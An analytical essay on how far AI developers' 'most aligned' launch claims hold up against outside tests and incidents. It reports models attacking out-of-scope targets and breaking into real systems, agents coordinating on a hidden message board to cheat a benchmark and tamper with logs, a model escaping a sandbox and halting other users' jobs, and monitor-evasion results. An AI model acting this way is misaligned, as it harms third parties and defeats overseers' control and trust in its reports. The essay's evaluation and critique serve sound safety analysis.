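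Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 5 as very low on 24 July. Six days later, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic raised the rating in its August risk report, saying that the incidents had increased its uncertainty but that its arguments "likely still support" the older rating.

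A company can reasonably raise a risk rating without changing the argument behind it. Suppose it is 95% sure that its safety argument is sound. If the argument is sound, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and if it isn't, the chance is 1 in 10. The overall risk is then about 0.6%, most of which comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If surprising incidents reduce the company's confidence to 85%, the overall risk rises to about 1.6%.

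Anthropic had reason to be unsure because, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the incident at the UK institute when it published the risk report.

Mythos 5.1 came out about two weeks after the report, and Anthropic kept the rating at "low". The model slightly weakened one part of the case for that rating because it was better than Mythos Preview at some hidden tasks. LinuxArena tests whether a model can carry out a side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with extended thinking off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview succeeded 15% of the time in both settings, but against an older and weaker monitor. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 is not significantly better at undermining the company's current oversight than Mythos Preview was when it came out. That judgement depends on monitors improving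 about as fast as the models they watch.

### Launch claims under California law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025 as SB 53, also makes the accuracy of these findings a legal matter for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits these developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

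The rule's reach depends on what counts as a catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* gives the definition as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
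- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Most of the superlative safety claims developers make at launch probably fall outside this definition. Anthropic's claim about Opus 5 is mainly about accidents such as deleted files. One of the dangers behind OpenAI's "higher-risk scenarios" is a model helping someone plan a shooting, which isn't on the definition's list. Read literally, the definition may even exclude a cyberattack that a human directs with Astra's help, because the model would not be acting without human oversight.

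In its post of 1 September about the Critical rating, OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model to date" and presented alignment as a protection against the model attacking systems without permission. That claim is arguably about how the company manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI's statement in the same post that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" is much more clearly about catastrophic risk, as is Anthropic's rating of "low".

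A statement can fall under the rule without being false or misleading. OpenAI published tests in which Astra did better than its predecessor, and a vague superlative is hard to disprove. A more serious problem might be that on 1 September OpenAI described monitoring of Astra's reasoning as a second layer of protection without mentioning that this reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI disclosed this two days later, on the day of the launch. A court would probably consider what the company had published by the time people relied on the claim, and whether it had reasonable grounds for it.

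Critics object that the rule could discourage frankness, and a reader quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that saying nothing about catastrophic risk is safest for a company. The law partly addresses this concern by requiring large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a system card can satisfy the requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore can't drop these findings from their published documents, but they may have good legal reasons to keep them out of interviews and launch posts.

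## Outside tests and incidents after launch

On 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI launched Astra as its best-aligned model, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Astra had attacked targets outside its assignment far more often than its predecessor. In the safety overview, OpenAI had written that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope".

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes AISI's test. The model is given a hacking exercise and a list of the networks it may attack. The exercise is very hard, earlier attempts have failed, and the model seems to have an internet connection that the instructions don't mention. The testers count how often it goes after people or software outside the exercise. Other AI models invent the result of every command, so nothing it does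 has real effects.

The most serious outcome is a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder puts harmful code into software that other people rely on. AISI generated 100 scenarios and ran each five times. Astra tried to deliver harmful code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. It considers all the rates lower bounds because some runs ended while the model was still stuck on an early step.

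That article's headline fits only some of the runs. In the main test, the instructions listed what was in scope but did not mention the public internet. AISI then reran the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, with an added sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A model that disregards such a sentence 8% of the time is still a serious problem. With so few runs, the true rate in these scenarios could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

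The choice of those ten scenarios is another selection effect, this time against Astra, but it doesn't explain the gap with Sol. Even if the headline rates include the ten, leaving them out would lower Astra's rate only to about 27%, while Sol's would be at most 7%.

### Whether the two results conflict

OpenAI's best evidence that Astra stays in scope was its own hacking exercise, which tempts a model to cheat by attacking part of the test system. Both tests use very hard hacking problems and omit the safeguards in customers' versions, but they produce opposite rankings.

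| | OpenAI's exercise | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden target | A planted weak point in the test system | Outside people and their software |
| What surrounds the model | A hacking benchmark with added decoys | A world invented by other AI models |
| Out-of-scope attacks by GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 6.3% |
| Out-of-scope attacks by GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The launch post gives 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same exercise. The card's 55.4% is for the highest reasoning setting, which may explain the difference.

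Both results can be correct because they measure different behaviours. Astra may have learned not to attack the scoring system without also learning not to deceive outsiders. Its training penalised cheating, and attacking a test system resembles cheating more than deceiving an outside programmer does.

AISI's result conflicts with OpenAI's general claim, drawn from its own tests, that Astra is "better at staying within its authorized scope." That claim describes an average over many situations, so whether it is true depends on how common each kind is. If every situation resembled one of the two tests, and their rates held, Astra would go out of scope less often than Sol unless more than about 71% of cases resembled AISI's. But attacking an uninvolved third party is surely worse than raiding a decoy. If it is ten times as bad, Astra does more harm than Sol once about 19% of cases resemble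 AISI's. Nobody knows the real proportions, and both tests deliberately use extreme cases.

Astra still does better in OpenAI's other tests, in offices and on coding tasks, which are more like most customers' work. Security professionals who use Astra with fewer cyber restrictions probably come closest to AISI's set-up, so they have the most reason to take its result seriously.

### Asking permission and suspecting a simulation

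Astra asked permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs on the ten hardest scenarios, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. This would be an advantage in an ordinary conversation, where a person could say no, but AISI was simulating an agent working alone. The model therefore received the same automatic reply to every question, an instruction to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated that reply as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated.

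It also attacked some targets that it had classified as out of scope. Its stated reasons included that the attack was designed to be harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, and that no other route was left. OpenAI gives a similar account of how its models go wrong on coding tasks.

The main doubt about AISI's result is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. If that made it careless, 29.2% is too high as a guide to real behaviour. Souly and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, and that it may explain part of the gap with Sol, since Astra voiced such suspicions more often. They give three reasons to worry anyway:

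- Astra often attacked while unsure whether its target was real, and in some cases after calling the target probably real.
- Some of its evidence of a simulation was wrong. It once called a string of characters fake because it counted 63 of them, when there were 64.
- The instructions limited the scope whether or not the surroundings were real.

An earlier version of the test also provides weak evidence that Astra didn't attack only because it saw through the simulation. In AISI's preliminary findings, which OpenAI included in Astra's system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 once the scope was explicit. AISI then made the simulation more realistic, which should have lowered the rate if seeing through it were the only reason for the attacks, but the later rate was 29.2%. The comparison is limited because AISI changed other parts of the test too, and the two counts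 may not cover exactly the same conduct.

The preliminary findings in the card included no figure for Sol, the older model. At launch, the card showed that Astra sometimes attacked outsiders in simulation, and Transformer's launch coverage contrasted this finding with the "most aligned" claim. Only AISI's later report showed that Sol did so less often. OpenAI's change log lists three rounds of revisions to the card up to 29 September, none of which added the comparison.

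In a separate test, AISI found no signs that Astra would sabotage AI safety research without being asked to.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability when the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then into Hugging Face's.

OpenAI gradually clarified which models took part in the Hugging Face breach. On 21 July, it first identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A week later, OpenAI (2026) said the second model was a research prototype that it had never meant to release and had since deactivated. In its August technical report, OpenAI attributed much of the activity to this prototype. Astra was not involved.

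Most of the conduct therefore came from a model that OpenAI had made no launch claims about. No system card covers such a prototype, but it can do harm from inside the company's test environment before the public has heard of it. OpenAI now accounts for this in its rules for Astra, monitoring all of the model's tool use internally and requiring it to pass alignment tests before staff can use it.

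GPT-5.6 Sol had a system card, but only after the break-in did OpenAI build several of the tests that reveal the model's weaknesses. In a sample of runs from one of them, the exercise with decoys, Sol speculated about whether other agents were present and whether it could contact them 43% of the time, compared with under 4% for Astra. Customers learned of Sol's faults mainly when OpenAI could report that a newer model had improved on them, as was the case with GPT-5's score of 27% on mental health conversations.

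OpenAI concluded that the models' actions were unintended and a by-product of trying to solve the tests. It had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure their underlying ability. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, also investigated, together with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

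According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents, each in its own sealed environment, used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. METR counted about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, and judged that the attack seemed mainly motivated by wanting to understand how the scorer worked.

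OpenAI and the outside investigators trace the conduct to the tests the agents were trying to pass, so there is no sign of a wider plan against the company. But the agents' attempts to tamper with logs are serious for system cards, because a developer that can't trust its logs can't trust the scores it publishes. The benchmark was ExploitGym, which both OpenAI and Anthropic reported in their September cards. AISI had already announced in a 21 July blog post that it had found cheating in all of its own cyber tests.

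The message board also undermines a common assumption in this kind of testing, that each run is independent. With invented numbers, suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way to cheat. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 0.70

If the agents can't communicate, about 1.2 of them will cheat on average. If the first to succeed tells all the others, the average rises to about 840. Testing one agent at a time would give a rate of 0.1% in both cases.

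### Other tests that reached real systems

On 24 July, Anthropic launched Opus 5 as its safest model at avoiding reckless actions. On 30 July, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Help Net Security reports that a misconfiguration had left an outside firm's test environment connected to the open internet. According to Anadolu Agency, the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and the incidents dated back to April. The agency also reports that malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

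Opus 5 was not among the models named, so the disclosure doesn't refute the claim about it. But it makes the claim less reassuring, because Anthropic was comparing Opus 5 with models that included Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. A new model can be the safest yet partly because its predecessors were less safe than the public knew. Anthropic also raised its rating of alignment risk in August because of the incidents.

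AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in one of its own routine hacking tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a total of 19 actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says Sol was responsible for two, which leaves 17 for Mythos 5. These counts don't show that Mythos 5 is the more reckless model, since a model that ran more often or got further in the exercise would have had more chances to misbehave.

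AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the classifiers that normally block attacks. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions and was more struck by the lack of network restrictions. He is right that the testers took a risk, but the agents targeted outsiders even though their instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. Companies also give their agents internet access for one purpose without listing every forbidden use, although those agents normally run with the classifiers on.

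AISI based its simulated test of Astra on these real cases, and Astra showed a wider range of misconduct in the simulation than the agents had in AISI's own incident. Basing tests on past incidents is a sensible way to learn from failures, but it finds only the kinds of failure already seen. AISI calls spotting new kinds an "urgent and open technical question".

In September, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files, according to Help Net Security. This incident did not come from a hacking test.

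### The model OpenAI didn't release

On the day AISI published its results for Astra, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to AISI's findings, on the grounds that current protections may not be enough for later models.

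OpenAI deserves credit for acting on a bad result, particularly since doing so probably cost it sales. The decision shows that its alignment tests can stop a launch, which critics of self-testing might reasonably doubt. But OpenAI had released Astra 25 days before AISI's report raised the same concern about scope. Without published scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell how much worse it was than Astra, or whether Astra would have passed the same tests.

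The decision affects how to read launch claims. Suppose half of the models a company trains behave better than the ones they would replace, and half behave worse. If the company releases only the better half, it can truthfully announce an improvement at every launch, even though training is as likely to make a model worse as better. This filter benefits customers, but it means that a long run of launches with the words "our most aligned model yet" wouldn't show that newer models tend to be safer. The July break-in shows that the models a company holds back can also do damage.

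GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, which suggests that OpenAI was satisfied with that model's conduct.

### A December test of hacking ability

Outside tests have supported OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra's hacking ability more than its praise of the model's alignment. AISI later tested Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI and a security firm built to be hard to break into, with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published on 1 December.

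| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had expected the test to last for months. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

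This result supports OpenAI's Critical rating, but it has limits. The network was small and had no human defenders, some protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version has stricter protections against high-risk requests. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

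The December test is not evidence against the claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol, because the models attacked the network on AISI's instructions.

### What outsiders can check

Outside evidence on alignment is still thin compared with what the companies collect themselves. METR's six days at OpenAI were enough to establish much of what the agents did, but finding out why a model behaves badly takes more access. The Decoder reports what METR wants for such investigations:

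- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour;
- complete transcripts, or access to the environments;
- interviews with staff;
- the ability to search the training data for similar incidents.

METR would also like developers to retrain models without certain parts of the data to see which parts cause the behaviour. Retraining a large model would be expensive, and developers have obvious reasons to keep their training data private. Without some of this access, though, outsiders can report that Astra attacked third parties more often than Sol but can only guess why.

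Another kind of outside assessment grades companies instead of models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index based on companies' policies, governance and disclosures. Reviewers for the summer 2025 edition graded seven companies and gave the highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic. Of the seven, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks.

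A company's grade can help readers decide how much to trust its own tests, but it can't show whether Astra is safer than Sol, because OpenAI made both. A company could raise its grade by publishing a result that makes its newest model look bad.

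## Whether better product scores mean a lower risk of catastrophe

Astra gives fewer harmful answers than GPT-5.6 Sol, resists more jailbreaks and stays within its instructions more often in OpenAI's tests. It is natural to conclude that the chance of a disaster has fallen too. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Better test scores mean fewer failures per use.
2. Fewer failures per use mean fewer failures in total.
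3. Fewer everyday failures mean fewer extreme ones.
4. The damage a failure can do stays the same.

### From test scores to failures per use

Scores track failures most closely when a test samples ordinary work. OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol, comes close to a direct count of failures per use, at least for that kind of work. Most safety tests are further from real use, even without the selection effect. The review *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the benchmarks it covered test only single exchanges.

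Tests meant to measure the same general quality can also rank models differently. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents on models from 2024 and 2025. AgentHarm gives a model harmful multi-step tasks. In R-Judge, the model judges whether records of other agents' work are unsafe. Of the 18 models that completed the main benchmarks, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B did best on AgentHarm but was worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge.

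Both results can be right, since the benchmarks measure different behaviour. But AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the model completes, so a model can look safe because it isn't capable enough to finish. This may partly explain the result for Llama-3.1-8B, which had the second-lowest score of the 18 models on a test of graduate-level science. It can't be the whole explanation, because the model with the lowest science score looked unsafe on AgentHarm.

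### Safety scores that track ability

Scores on some safety tests have the opposite problem, because they rise as a model becomes more capable, even if nobody has worked on its safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how common this is. The title is their word for presenting gains in ability as progress on safety. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense.
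2. They used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of these tests on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

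They set up the scores so that higher always meant safer.

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Treating groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three sets of attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
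| Avoiding flattery | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, and by that standard ETHICS and TruthfulQA were hardly distinct from them. Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked ability closely. A developer could improve its scores on those benchmarks just by training a larger model, which would probably also know more about weapons.

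Some safety scores improve with a model's general ability because of how they are calculated. The Brier score is a common measure of calibration, which is whether a model is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Suppose model A is always 60% sure and is right 60% of the time, while model B is always 90% sure and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier penalty for such a model is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers it gets right. The penalty is 0.24 for A and 0.09 for B, so B seems better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the Brier score and accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a calibration measure that leaves accuracy out.

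### Replies and later studies

One weakness of this argument is that a safety gain can be real even if it comes from greater ability. A patient who gets the right dose is equally safe whether the developer worked on safety or only trained a bigger model. Ren and colleagues mainly ask which research deserves credit and funding as safety research. Their finding undermines a company's claim to have made special progress on safety more than its claim that its model gives fewer wrong answers.

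The correlations can also change. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary for the AI Alignment Forum, the same team noted that TruthfulQA had been less closely tied to ability among weaker models, and predicted the same shift for sycophancy. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o and flattered users less, but OpenAI had trained it to flatter less, so this doesn't show that ability alone reduces flattery.

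A reader of that summary objected to the paper's use of "slope", which measures how much a safety score rises with ability, noting that the methods section never mentions it. The reader suggested reporting how widely models' scores vary instead. That variation matters for launch claims because a company can't advertise much of a gain on a test where all models score nearly the same.

Later studies have given mixed results:

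- *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models turn to dangerous tools, reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability.
- *AcademiClaw* (2026) found little connection between safety and the quality of the work in six AI agents.
- *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that models better at following instructions generally acted more safely on long computer tasks, though not reliably.

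The result can depend on the scoring rule even within a single benchmark. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between general knowledge and accuracy balanced across safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they counted just the safe records. The result can also depend on how many models are tested. With seven models, they saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (0.02). With 26 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.39 from zero to pass the usual significance test, so two of the three jailbreak correlations in *Safetywashing* could be due to chance.

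*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest follow-up, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. It found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in commercial launches, so a company may be presenting reasoning ability as fairness.

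In 2024, greater general ability didn't make models harder to jailbreak. If that still holds, Astra's better jailbreak resistance is stronger evidence of work on safety than its better medical answers are, since general ability might have produced the medical gains.

### When a safer model does more work

A model that fails less often per use can still cause more failures in total if people use it more. Suppose failures fall from 2 to 1 per 10,000 uses while annual use rises from 10 million to 30 million. Total failures then rise by half, from 2,000 to 3,000 a year. When use triples, the rate has to fall by more than two thirds before the total goes down.

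Better safety results can lead to wider use of a model. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it had seen "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment" in Claude Mythos Preview, and so was using it quite broadly, often with more access and less human involvement than earlier models had.

Developers can fairly reply that the extra uses may replace other ways of doing the same tasks. If the additional 20 million uses came from a rival's model that fails three times in 10,000, that model would have failed 6,000 times, so failures across both products would drop from 8,000 to 3,000. If people used to do the tasks themselves, the model's failures should be compared with their mistakes. The added failures are all a net increase only if the work is entirely new. A system card written before launch can't show which case applies, because nobody yet knows who will use the model or what they would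 otherwise have done.

The number of uses matters most for accidents, since every task an agent does is another chance for one. It matters less for deliberate misuse, because 20 million new users who want help with recipes would barely change the number of people trying to build a weapon, and one success may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Small failures and large ones

The best argument that fewer small failures mean fewer large ones is that the same defences, such as jailbreak resistance, classifiers and account checks, work against both.

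There is some evidence that a model that refuses one kind of harmful help tends to refuse others. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between models' safety on AgentHarm and on forbidden questions with jailbreaks attached, though the estimate is rough (interval 0.17 to 0.97). *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which reused the *Safetywashing* data, found that the three jailbreak benchmarks clearly correlated with each other, while many of the other safety benchmarks barely correlated. The link therefore seems to hold among kinds of harmful help, but there is much less reason to expect it to extend to accidents.

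Companies may also learn to catch large harms by measuring small ones. Anthropic's April risk update on Mythos Preview gives early experience with later problems as one reason to work now on the risk of an AI model sabotaging the organisation that uses it. Small faults in training can also spread, so a developer that finds one may prevent worse ones. Anthropic describes "emergent misalignment", in which training rewards a narrow and perhaps fairly harmless fault and the model then misbehaves in more dangerous ways elsewhere.

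It is uncertain how easily this happens. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models, but it did not find that small changes to its normal training readily produced subtle or consistent misalignment. That is reassuring, but it also suggests that correcting small faults may do less to prevent the worst ones. Anthropic questions how far the result applies to Mythos Preview because it ran the experiments on much weaker models.

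The link between better product scores and a lower risk of catastrophe is hardest to defend for a model that hides bad intentions. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle decide that it must avoid being caught, and so behave well for months. Such a model would have excellent everyday scores because it was hiding dangerous intentions. The company thinks this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, partly because it would have expected warning signs from earlier models. It gives that argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a bigger jump in ability than previous releases.

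Large failures can also have causes that small ones don't. A factory can halve the number of people who slip on its floors without making its boiler less likely to explode. Mythos Preview's severe incidents occurred in long sessions on networked computers, and Anthropic says its behavioural audits struggle to imitate such sessions. The company did not know how much risk early versions posed when it first let staff use them. An average score is also a poor guide to large failures because it counts every failure equally.

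Critics can add that money and attention go to whatever is easy to score. A developer can rerun a set of prompts on each new version, while an exercise like Anthropic's on crop disease needs several teams of people to study one model. Ren and colleagues note that popular benchmarks create competition and influence where research effort and funding go. "Most aligned" is also easier to put in a headline than a judgement about residual risk.

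Developers also have a reason not to test their models too thoroughly for dangerous abilities. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a company gains little from building the strongest possible attack with its own model. If the attack works and the company can't prevent it, the company must admit that it is releasing a dangerous product. This incentive is probably real, but in 2026 OpenAI tested Astra's attacks on real software and rated the model Critical, which is much of what Narayanan and Kapoor thought companies would avoid.

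### What each failure can do

The damage from a failure depends partly on what the model can reach. An agent with read-only access to one folder can't delete anything, and neither can a cleverer agent with the same access. Developers and customers can therefore hold the damage roughly constant with narrow permissions, sealed environments and backups. This is the best defence of the premise, but it works only if people keep these safeguards in place as the model improves.

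Early versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview show what can happen when the limits on a model fail. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sealed computer and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model got onto the open internet and sent the message, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. In another case, a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped all the similar jobs that other users were running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

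A weaker model might have been just as reckless in the first case and done no harm, because it would never have got out. Anthropic's risk update treats these as separate questions: whether a model attempts something harmful, and whether the attempt succeeds. The number of completed harms is then

tasks × chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

In an invented example, an older model attempts something harmful in 10 of every million tasks and succeeds 5% of the time, which gives 0.5 completed harms per million tasks. Its successor attempts only 4 but succeeds 40% of the time, which gives 1.6. An alignment test that counts attempts would show a 60% improvement, although completed harms had more than tripled. Anthropic saw only a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions, and says that changes to training greatly improved the final model.

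The same reasoning applies to misuse, because a more capable model that refuses as often as its predecessor gives more useful help to anyone who gets past its refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates danger by multiplying a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by a proxy for its ability to answer them. In two families of open models, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, the gap in estimated danger between models with and without their safeguards grew with model size. Two families are too few to establish a general rule, and the proxy for ability used harmless questions.

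Greater ability can also make some failures milder. For instance, a model that programs better may notice a mistake and restore the files before anyone needs them. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but say they could do more harm if used maliciously. Whether the average failure gets worse therefore depends on the kind of failure.

### Four levels of "safer"

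"Safer" can describe an answer, a model, a deployed system or the world, and evidence that one of these is safer is often weak evidence that the next one is.

| Level | Meaning | Launch claims at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Safer answer | Replies to a set of test requests do less harm | Astra is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" |
| Safer model | The model itself behaves better across many situations | Opus 5 is Anthropic's safest at avoiding reckless actions; Astra is "better aligned" than Sol |
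| Safer deployed system | The model does less harm once its safeguards, permissions and users are included | OpenAI calls Astra's safeguards "sufficient"; Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1's alignment risk "low" |
| Safer world | People are less likely to come to harm than if the company had not released the model | None |

Nearly all the superlatives in launch posts describe models or their answers. OpenAI and Anthropic do make claims about deployed systems, but they judge the remaining risk to be acceptable, not lower than before. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk in August.

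Claims about deployed systems are also hard to support. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes a 100-point scheme for checking such claims. It gives the most weight, 18 points, to safeguards and residual risk, because many public safety claims fail on this point. A document may describe a danger well without showing how much a safeguard reduces it.

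Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can deal with misuse mainly inside the model. Their example is a phishing email, which may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the web page it links to, which the model isn't shown, so even a model with a perfect harmless response rate could write the email. They would rather rely on defences such as email scanners.

They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, so blanket statements don't help. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Part of the original essay is also out of date. It argued in 2024 that language models mostly gave would-be bioterrorists information they could find online. Anthropic now treats its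 strongest models as able to significantly help people with basic training build biological weapons, though partly as a precaution.

The effect of a release on the world's overall risk depends on what it adds to existing dangers, which Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model that costs under $300 to jailbreak, strong safeguards on Astra protect few people from that attacker. The safeguards matter far more for hacking tasks that only Astra can do. A release can also reduce harm by helping defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. Anthropic argued along these lines when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners, judging that the model's promise, especially for cyber defence, justified the risks. Someone could accept that judgement and still think the risk of a catastrophe had gone up.
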